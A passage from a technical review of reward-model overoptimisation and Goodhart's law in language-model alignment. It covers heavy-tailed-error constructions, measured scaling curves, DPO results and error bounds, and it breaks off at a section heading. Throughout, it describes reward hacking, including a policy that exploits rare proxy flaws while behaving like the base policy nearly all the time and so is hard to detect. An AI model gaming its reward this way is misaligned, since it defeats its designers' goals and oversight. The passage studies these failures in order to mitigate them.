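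Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models, which generate text token by token and receive a reward that depends only on the finished text. By Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed, a policy with very small KL divergence from the base policy has almost the same average utility. Together, these theorems imply that a policy can have an enormous proxy reward and no gain in true utility. They don't require V and X to be independent.

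*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post on the same results, warns that such a policy would be difficult to detect from its actions because it behaves like the base policy nearly all the time. A commenter objected that training could hardly find this policy without sampling some of the extreme outputs, whose rewards would stand out. The reply accepted the criticism and pointed to possible future training methods in which people can't inspect the outliers.

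The theorems also don't show whether training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow, and that V might then grow too. They did deliberately produce the basic failure in an experiment. They treated a reward model's score as true utility, added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and trained the language model Pythia 1B with a KL target of 0.5. The proxy reward passed 10⁹ and the text filled up with "the". Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

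The construction works because KL divergence can stay small even when a tiny set of outputs becomes vastly more probable, by a factor of 10¹³ in the example above. Best-of-n can't do this because it makes an output at most n times as probable as before. The 2024 post suggests capping this factor directly or using a bounded reward.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL as a limiting case. Higher orders penalise large probability ratios more. At order 2, the policy in the example is about 18 nats from the base policy, compared with 0.0003 under KL. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward for a class of heavy tails that excludes power laws.

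They also raised a reward model's scores to powers of up to 10, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the transformed scores. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The theorem concerns only the proxy, so it doesn't guarantee any true utility.

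### A KL penalty with light-tailed error

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues is the optimistic counterpart. The optimiser maximises E[U] − β·KL, where β is the penalty strength. If V and X are light-tailed and V is unbounded, then V grows without bound under the optimal policy as β goes to zero. Independence is not in the theorem's statement, but section 5.2 adds it as an assumption.

The optimal policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). When V and X are independent, the factor exp(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy achieves the same utility as one that optimises V itself with the same β.

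The error does increase the KL divergence needed to gain a given amount of true utility. If true utility has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and β = 0.5, true utility rises by 2 with a KL divergence of 10 nats. A perfect proxy would achieve the same rise with 2 nats. The argument also requires the error's tail to be lighter than every exponential. With exponential error, the objective has no maximum when β is at or below the error's mean.

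### When the error depends on utility

Critics of the model most often attack its independence assumption. Forum readers argued that a proxy usually fails because it tracks the goal in familiar situations and stops tracking it elsewhere. For example, smiling faces indicate happy people, but not in a world full of artificial faces, and a good judge can rate research proposals, but not one that contains skilful manipulation. Others thought it unnatural even to split the proxy into V + X, since the difference between two arbitrary functions will depend on both.

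Thomas and Kwa agreed that assuming error and utility are independent is very strong, but defended it as a starting point. Some features of a plan make it better, while others, such as sophisticated wording, only raise its rating. If the two kinds of features vary separately, error and utility are roughly independent.

An example in a footnote of the 2024 paper shows that the assumption is hard to weaken. V again has variance 1. The error averages zero at every level of V, so the proxy is unbiased. The error has variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and the proxy is exact everywhere else. The table compares expected true utility when the proxy is above a threshold, for this proxy and for one with independent error of variance 4.

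| Threshold t | Independent error | Error only for V between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |
| limit | no bound | 1 |

An output with V above 1 gets no help from error, so it passes the threshold only if V itself is high enough. At high thresholds, such outputs are much rarer than mediocre outputs with a large error, so most of the selected outputs are mediocre. As the threshold rises, selection slowly moves to the top of the band, where V = 1. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but direct calculation gives 1. Their point still holds, because V levels off instead of growing without bound.

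The proxy with the worse limit is also more accurate on average. Its mean squared error is 2.7, against 4 for the proxy with independent error, and it is no noisier at any level of V. Making the measurement exact for the best outputs removed the positive errors that had helped them get selected. So improving a proxy's average accuracy can turn a good fixed-proxy limit into a poor one.

Other forms of dependence can make selection harmful. Gui and colleagues show that if the error is normally distributed but its spread varies with utility, best-of-n eventually selects the utility level where the spread is largest. If that level is below average, the result is worse than picking at random. In simulations where errors were largest at low utility, best-of-n was worse than random choice by n = 512 in the worst case. The proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83 in one of the failing cases, so a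 test of its ordinary ranking ability would have given little warning.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* gives an even more extreme case, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of utility and only the thickness of its tail changes. The tail is thickest for the worst outputs, and expected utility goes to minus infinity as selection increases. The rare flaw is a simpler example of error that depends on utility, since the proxy is wrong only about the worst outputs. The proxy scores in that example are bounded, so bounding the score does not make unlimited selection safe, although it does rule out Theorem 1's construction.

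### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They gave 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens to two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They then used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that Llama 7B-chat had generated.

Scores looked approximately normal for the Pythia model on random text and for Starling on generated text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Generated text is the more relevant test because it resembles what a base policy would produce.

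Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also used an adversarial search that changes tokens step by step to increase Starling's score. The highest score it found was 2.24, for a sequence that Llama would essentially never write. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would be 13.35 nats from Llama.

The paper gives the resulting gain in reward as 0.0257, but its formula, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. The printed result would be right if the base reward were −0.3329. Either gain is tiny, whereas the best use of 13.35 nats would raise the average reward by about 5.2 standard deviations if rewards were normally distributed.

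This is evidence against the kind of exploit Theorem 1 describes, but only for these two small models and this search method, which covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't strictly imply light-tailed errors, since large values of V and X could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual. Scores over a finite set of texts are always bounded, so the theorem's practical relevance depends on whether the distribution looks heavy-tailed over the range an optimiser can reach.

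Zhang and colleagues likewise say that widely used open reward models are often approximately light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data. Rewards tied to real-world outcomes may be heavy-tailed. Financial returns are, and agents that exploit bugs in a physics simulation can reach values thousands of times larger than normal. Clipping the reward would remove the tail but could introduce a new error. For instance, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

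### Why light tails and overoptimisation can coexist

These measurements are puzzling because Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall under strong optimisation, which Theorem 4 would rule out if errors were light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on utility, because outputs with large errors may have features that reward models score highly and people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used might have heavy-tailed errors even if the open ones do not.

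The tail of the score distribution can't show whether unlimited best-of-n selection helps. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so stretching the scores, as Zhang and colleagues did, would make their distribution heavy-tailed without changing which outputs are chosen. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the shape of the scores near their maximum to decide how strongly to select for each prompt. This requires no labels, but the shape alone isn't enough to tell whether the highest-scoring outputs are good.

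Gui and colleagues measured this directly by comparing the true quality of the top-ranked outputs with the average for the same prompt. Best-of-n can decline only if quality falls somewhere as rank rises. They applied the method to public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks with checkable answers and several reward models. Such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. But 32 answers per prompt are too few to reveal a flaw confined to the top thousandth of the ranking.

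## Measured curves for a reward model that stays fixed

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested much stronger selection, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt. They kept each reward model fixed, optimised against it with best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and measured true utility throughout. Several later experiments use the same design.

### The experiment

The gold reward model has 6 billion parameters. OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early language model built to follow users' instructions. The proxies have the same GPT-3 architecture as the gold model and between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most experiments, the base policy is a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already trained on answers written by people.

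To train the proxies, Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 pairs of answers, labelled the answer with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred, and held back a tenth of the pairs for testing. Since these labels have no noise, a proxy's errors come mainly from its limited size and data. Human labellers sometimes choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out this source of overoptimisation. They also caution that the results may not carry over to human judges, because reward models correlate with one another.

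For reinforcement learning, they used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the policy's weights in small steps to raise the proxy score. They used a KL penalty only in the runs that tested its effect. Afterwards, they shifted the scores so that the base policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

The curves are smooth only after averaging over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can change erratically as the number of candidates grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest among 10 candidates. Among 100 candidates, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. That answer had a higher proxy score than "A sponge" (0.90 against 0.23) but a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Among 30,000, the proxy's highest-scoring answer was about a pothole, with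 a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole answer above "A sponge".

### Two fitted curves

For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues measure how far the policy has moved by its square root, d = √KL. By the usual formula for best-of-n, d is 1.2 at n = 10, 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. They found that the gain in gold reward over the base policy follows

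R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty strength β of the previous section. The slope of the first curve is α − 2βd, and that of the second is α − β − β log d. Setting each slope to zero gives the peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
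| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |
| KL there, as a multiple of KL at the peak | 4 | about 7.4 |

(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest gold reward, but that is the distance at which it occurs.)

The multiples in the last row correspond to far more extra computation for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. If best-of-n peaks at 100 candidates, the formula predicts that the whole gain is lost only at about 5 million. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose its whole gain after about 2,700.

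The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which removed the infinite slope but made the formula extrapolate substantially worse. The flaw matters for their estimate of the gain from repeated retraining, because each round covers only a short distance.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies tolerate more optimisation. With a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons of data, the coefficients changed roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and β fell as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, so β alone accounts for the differences. The peak is very sensitive to β. With an invented α of 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises its height from 1.36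 to 1.79.

As with the rare flaw, the order of the limits matters. For any fixed β above zero, both formulas go to minus infinity as d grows. At a fixed d, gold reward approaches αd as β shrinks to zero, and αd grows without bound as d increases. But the measured trend in β can't continue forever. If β falls by a fixed amount each time the parameter count doubles, it reaches zero at some finite size, where the formulas imply that no amount of optimisation is too much. The measurements stop at 3 billion parameters, so they don't support that conclusion.

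More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once barely lowered the test loss, from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693), while using 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The coefficients varied less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have since proposed a law for how the peak gain grows with the number of comparisons, and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

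Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and training data. They describe their evidence as weak.

The size of the policy made little difference, although a more capable model might be expected to find the proxy's flaws sooner. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

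Runs with and without a KL penalty had about the same gold reward at the same KL. The penalty made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping early would, and widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more generally, the designer still has to choose a penalty strength that stops the policy before gold reward falls, which requires some idea of where the peak is.

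### The coefficients and the kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients with Manheim and Garrabrant's categories and attribute the shortfall in α to the regressional effect. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d. If the error is normal and independent, a fixed share of the proxy score is true utility, so gold reward should follow a straight line with a smaller slope, equal to α.

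The normal-error example from the previous section behaves this way. As the number of candidates rises from 10 to a million, true utility divided by d stays between 0.58 and 0.61, compared with 1.30 to 1.36 for a perfect proxy. The noise lowers the slope but leaves β at practically zero.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes β mostly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. On this reading, β falls in larger proxies because what they learn holds up better outside their training data. Causal effects would look the same as regressional ones in these experiments.

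This is an interpretation of fitted curves, since nobody measured the mechanisms separately. Independent heavy-tailed error also bends the curve downwards, so a decline alone doesn't establish the extremal effect.

### Methods without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found similar curves for methods that skip the reward model. The best-known of these is direct preference optimization (DPO). It takes the previous section's formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward r. With a penalty of strength λ, this gives

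r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO substitutes this expression for the reward when fitting the comparisons, so learning the reward and training the policy become a single step. The implied reward changes as the policy trains, while the set of comparisons stays fixed.

Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. As a stand-in for true utility, they used how often GPT-4 rated a model's summary above the one in the data set. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. At 6.9 billion parameters, runs with weaker penalties did best after only a quarter of the data. Correcting for length, a known weakness of DPO, did not remove the decline.

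The smallest model's performance started to decline almost immediately, whereas IPO at 6.9 billion parameters showed little or no overoptimisation. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger proxy. The result therefore need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size hardly matters.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. *RePO* (2025) also fitted the formula well to another direct method, after replacing KL with the average difference in implied reward between preferred and rejected answers. But win rates must stay between 0% and 100%, so the formula can describe only part of the curve in these experiments.

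### Larger judges and other tasks

The rise and fall also occurs outside instruction following and summarising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports it for best-of-n on school mathematics problems with several standard reward models. When its method subtracted an estimate of uncertainty from each score, accuracy kept improving with n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that control robots from images and instructions, and found that a larger n favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high. Choosing a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked, helped only modestly.

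Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used larger reward models, which compare two stories and write out a verdict. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes for short stories, and it matched 79% of held-out votes. The proxy judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the policies 0.6 to 8 billion. During training, the policy kept generating new pairs of stories, and a proxy judge, fixed for the whole run, picked the better story in each pair.

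They compared versions of the policy by Elo rating, the chess system that turns wins and losses into a score. One type of judge gave only a verdict, and the other reasoned first. Between its best point and the end of training, a policy lost an average of 60 Elo points with a verdict-only judge and 130 with a reasoning judge.

The six strongest configurations had their highest gold ratings between steps 420 and 460, and training ended at about step 460. With more training, gold reward could have levelled off, declined or kept rising.

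Two of their results seem at odds with Gao and colleagues'. First, reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed test pairs at every size, yet verdict-only judges led to higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Equal test performance therefore doesn't guarantee equal robustness, at least between judges that differ in how they were trained and how they answer. Second, larger policies peaked sooner under reasoning judges, at about step 130 with 8 billion parameters and step 320 with 4 billion, while smaller ones peaked near the end of training. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL rather than training step, so both findings may be right.

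It is less clear how well the gold ratings measure writing quality. In one configuration, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line. A second, larger judge preferred the stories from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

### How far the curves extend

A peak measured for one optimiser doesn't give a safe KL limit for another. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly while adding little KL, as in Kwa and colleagues' construction. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the two scores but peaked at a higher gold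 reward.

The best-of-n forecast is the strongest evidence that the curves extrapolate within a single method. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, though this sixtyfold increase in n extends d by only 30%. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and compared the result with the rest. That is a weaker test, because they had not committed to the formula before collecting the later data.

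The choice of formula makes a huge difference further out. If x is the distance as a multiple of the distance at the peak, gold reward as a multiple of its peak value is x(2 − x) for the best-of-n formula and x(1 − log x) for the reinforcement learning formula:

| Distance, as a multiple of the peak's | Best-of-n formula | Reinforcement learning formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
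| 2 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 10 | −80 | −13 |
| 100 | −9,800 | −361 |

Rafailov and colleagues found that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fits their win rates about as well as the reinforcement learning formula does. Data from around the peak aren't enough to tell which formula would be right at ten times the distance.

Neither can hold indefinitely. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that if the reward's tails under the base policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy at distance d = √KL can have an average reward more than √2 · σ · d above or below the base policy's. Gains therefore grow at most in proportion to √KL, whatever the algorithm.

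The same bound applies to losses, so gold reward can fall at most in proportion to d. The best-of-n formula falls like d² and the reinforcement learning formula like d log d, so both eventually violate the bound, though this may not happen until well past the point of serious harm. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and σ = 1, the best-of-n formula peaks at 4 nats and first violates the bound at about 93 nats, where it gives a loss of nearly 14 standard deviations.

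True reward may also peak more than once. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible shapes for true reward: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and a steady fall. They claim in Theorem 1 that best-of-n produces only these shapes for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. Suppose that true reward is 1 for outputs between the 40th and 80th percentiles of the proxy's ranking, 1 again between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. Expected true reward is then 0.48 at n = 2, 0.03 at n = 25, 0.70 at n = 2,500 and below 0.01 at n = 60,000.

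The theorem's conclusion holds if true utility rises to a single peak and then falls along the ranking. Khalaf and colleagues use this conclusion to find the best n from a sample of outputs with known true scores. If there were more than one peak, their search could stop at the wrong one.

A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum answer length can produce only finitely many answers, each with a finite gold score. As n goes to infinity with the proxy fixed, best-of-n returns the answer with the highest proxy score for each prompt. Gold reward therefore settles at the average gold score of those answers, which could be higher or lower than the starting value.

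No experiment of this kind comes close to the limit. If the answer the proxy scores highest has 100 tokens and the base policy gives each of them a probability of one half, finding it takes about 10³⁰ candidates and moves the policy 69 nats from the base. A curve that ends at 10 nats can't show how good that answer is, because that depends on the proxy's error on that one answer.

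## Average error and worst-case error: which kind of fidelity protects

A claim that a reward model is "accurate to within 0.01" could mean that the error is at most 0.01 on every possible output, or that it averages 0.01 over the base policy's outputs. In the first case, even unlimited optimisation leads to an output whose true value is at most 0.02 below that of the best one. In the second, it can lead to the worst possible output.

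### A small error everywhere

Suppose that the proxy U differs from true utility V by at most ε on every output. Let a be the output with the highest proxy score and b the output with the highest true utility. Then

V(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because the proxy is off by at most ε at a,

U(a) ≥ U(b), because a has the highest proxy score,

U(b) ≥ V(b) − ε, because the proxy is off by at most ε at b.

Together these give V(a) ≥ V(b) − 2ε.

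This argument doesn't depend on the strength of the optimiser. The same three lines apply if a and b are the best of n candidates, so at every n the designer loses at most 2ε compared with selecting on true utility. The loss can be as large as 2ε. If two outputs have true utilities of 0 and 2ε and the proxy gives both a score of ε, an unlucky tie-break picks the worse one.

Small errors add up when an agent acts over many steps. If each step's reward is off by up to ε and each step counts 1% less than the one before, the total can be off by 100ε, and the bound on the loss becomes 200ε.

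This kind of fidelity is very hard to verify, because random testing can easily miss a rare error like the one in the first section. It may also be unrealistic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that definitions that cap the error everywhere don't apply to many realistic failures, because the proxy is off by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

### A small error on average

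Now let ε be the average size of the error over the base policy's outputs. Best-of-n returns candidate a, while a perfect proxy would have picked candidate b from the same n draws. By the argument above, the loss V(b) − V(a) is at most the error at a plus the error at b. If a and b are the same candidate, there is no loss. Otherwise, their two errors add up to at most the total error of all n candidates. Each draw from the base policy has an expected error of ε, so the expected loss is at most nε.

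The factor n also limits how much more likely a bad output can become. An output can only win if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw.

A similar bound uses the root-mean-square error δ, the square root of the average squared error. It applies to any optimised policy π. The expected error under π is the base policy's average of (π/π₀) times the error, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

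δ · √(1 + χ²),

where the chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π/π₀ over the outputs of π, minus 1. For best-of-n, 1 + χ² is at most n²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. Allowing for the error at b as well, the loss is at most about √(2n) · δ.

| Candidates n | Largest possible loss if the average error is 0.001 | Largest possible loss if the root-mean-square error is 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
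| 100 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 60,000 | 60 | 0.35 |

The last column looks much safer because it assumes a root-mean-square error of 0.001, which is a far stricter requirement than an average error of the same size. Squaring gives rare large errors much more weight. The rare flaw has an average error of about 0.0001 but a root-mean-square error of about 0.1. With 10,000 candidates, the bound based on average error, nε, limits its loss to 1.01, while the bound based on root-mean-square error limits it to about 14. The actual loss is 1.005, so the nε bound can be almost exact.

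KL divergence gives no bound of this kind, because a policy can make a few outputs vastly more probable while barely increasing the KL divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, does give such a bound, because it equals log(1 + χ²).

### Can the average error be small enough for unlimited optimisation?

The answer depends on whether we fix the base policy or the error first.

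For a fixed base policy over a finite set of outputs, let p be the probability of the least likely output. Since a and b each have probability at least p, their errors can add up to at most ε/p, so the loss from unlimited optimisation is also at most ε/p. So for this base policy, and for any loss the designer will accept, some positive average error is small enough to keep the loss within that limit.

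If ε is fixed instead, a base policy can produce the worst output with a probability far below ε, and a proxy can score that output slightly above the best one and all others correctly. The average error is then below ε, but unlimited optimisation selects the worst output. This works for every ε above zero, so no fixed average error is small enough for all base policies.

A language model has a fixed base policy, but this gives little protection. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, so p, the probability of the least likely text, is at most 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require an average error below 10⁻⁴⁷⁰. So in practice, a low error on test data doesn't imply low *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result.

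Huang and colleagues compare the optimiser with a chosen good policy instead of with the best possible output. They measure the base policy's *coverage* of this comparison policy by C = 1 + χ², where a smaller C means better coverage. If the comparison policy always gives one particular answer, which the base policy gives once in 10,000 attempts, C is 10,000.

They prove that the square root in the mean-square bound is unavoidable. For any selection algorithm and any value of C from 16 up to the largest possible for the base policy, there are a true reward and a reward model with root-mean-square error δ for which the algorithm falls short of some comparison policy, with coverage number at most C, by at least

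¼ · √C · δ.

With C = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.25. Even unlimited computation doesn't help while the error and the base policy stay fixed. InferenceTimePessimism can match the limit because it penalises χ² divergence. Best-of-n can match it only if n is well chosen and a stricter form of coverage holds, one that limits how much more probable any single answer is under the comparison policy than under the base policy. Huang and colleagues point out that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their bounds may be too pessimistic.

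### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Designers usually have typical behaviour in mind when they choose a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Among human drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so speed seems a reasonable proxy. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

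Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They call such a proxy *hackable* if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the gain in true reward. If the proxy reward rises by g, the gain is at least

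(g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations under the base policy. The theorem assumes that the optimised policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, we can work out how high the correlation must be before the theorem guarantees any improvement from best-of-n:

| Candidates n | Proxy gain g | √χ² | Correlation needed |
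|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.0 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 22 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 71 | 0.9985 |

If r is fixed below 1, the guarantee disappears as n grows, but for any fixed n it approaches the full proxy gain as r approaches 1. True reward can still rise without the guarantee. In the section on random error, the proxy with normal error has a correlation of only 0.45 with true utility, yet selecting from 10,000 candidates raised true utility by 1.72. The guarantee is weaker than that result because the theorem covers every proxy with the same correlation, including those whose errors are all in the worst places.

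For agents, the χ² in the theorem compares *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the choices made at each step can miss large differences in outcomes. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost any penalty based on the choices alone fails to give a general guarantee like theirs.

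In each of the five environments tested, the proxy correlated with true reward until training optimised it. The proxy in the diabetes simulation emphasised the cost of insulin. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands) on the true reward, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to −599. Training with a χ² penalty on occupancy instead raised it to −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. These results are for the best penalty strength in each case, which a designer who can't measure true reward would have to guess.

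For language models that answer a single prompt, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence matters. With a larger reward model serving as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, policies trained with the KL penalty scored 16.81, and those trained with the χ² penalty scored 16.94. However, results with the KL penalty varied between runs by more than the gap between the two penalties.

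*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same worst-case idea during training, by training the policy against a set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward functions are not hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, meaning that maximising them can't leave the designer worse off than the base policy does.

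### Proxies that never rank two policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much higher standard. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, not counting pairs that either reward ranks as tied.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse set of clean rooms above a better one, so the proxy and the true reward are an unhackable pair. If it counts only the attic, it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which together are worth twice as much to the owner.

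But even the first proxy fails once the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The proxy scores the first policy 1 and the second 0.9, but their true values are 1 and 1.9.

This illustrates the main theorem, which says that if the set of policies includes all randomised ones, a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions increase in different directions, some small change in these frequencies raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because there is still room for small changes.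 With a finite set of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without being constant or ranking all policies as the true reward does, as long as the policies don't all behave identically.

This result holds the environment and both reward functions fixed, and it does not depend on optimisation pressure or the size of the proxy's error. A proxy within ε of the true reward everywhere is usually hackable under this definition, even though maximising it loses at most 2ε.

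Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The claim about hackability is well supported, but the claim about safety doesn't follow from it if "safely" allows for small losses. They acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable proxy won't necessarily cause harm. They also suggest counting only mistakes larger than some tolerance. Any proxy with a worst-case error of ε meets that weaker standard with a tolerance of 2ε.

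### The angle between two reward functions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses the same linearity to explain why true reward may rise before it falls. It represents every possible policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. In a finite environment, these points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and finitely many corners. A reward function is a direction in this space, and optimising it means moving as far as possible in that direction.

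If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving through the interior in the proxy's direction raises both. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the surface. The proxy keeps rising, but the true reward may start to fall. Each further turn brings the same risk, and the proxy rises more slowly after each one.

This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the true reward is at most an angle θ from the proxy, and the path is at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, the path is at an angle of φ + θ to the true reward, so the true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. The optimiser should therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times what it would be if the optimiser could move freely. This threshold is 17% for θ = 10 degrees and 50% for θ = 30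 degrees.

The paper tests this in small simulated environments such as grids and trees, with proxies at a range of angles to the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also needs a correct upper limit on θ. If the real angle exceeds that limit, the result may be as bad as with no rule.

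The angle θ is fixed while optimisation increases. If we choose the environment and true reward first, a small enough angle guarantees that the proxy's best corner is also best for the true reward, because there are only finitely many corners. But no single angle is small enough for every environment.

### Treating means as ends

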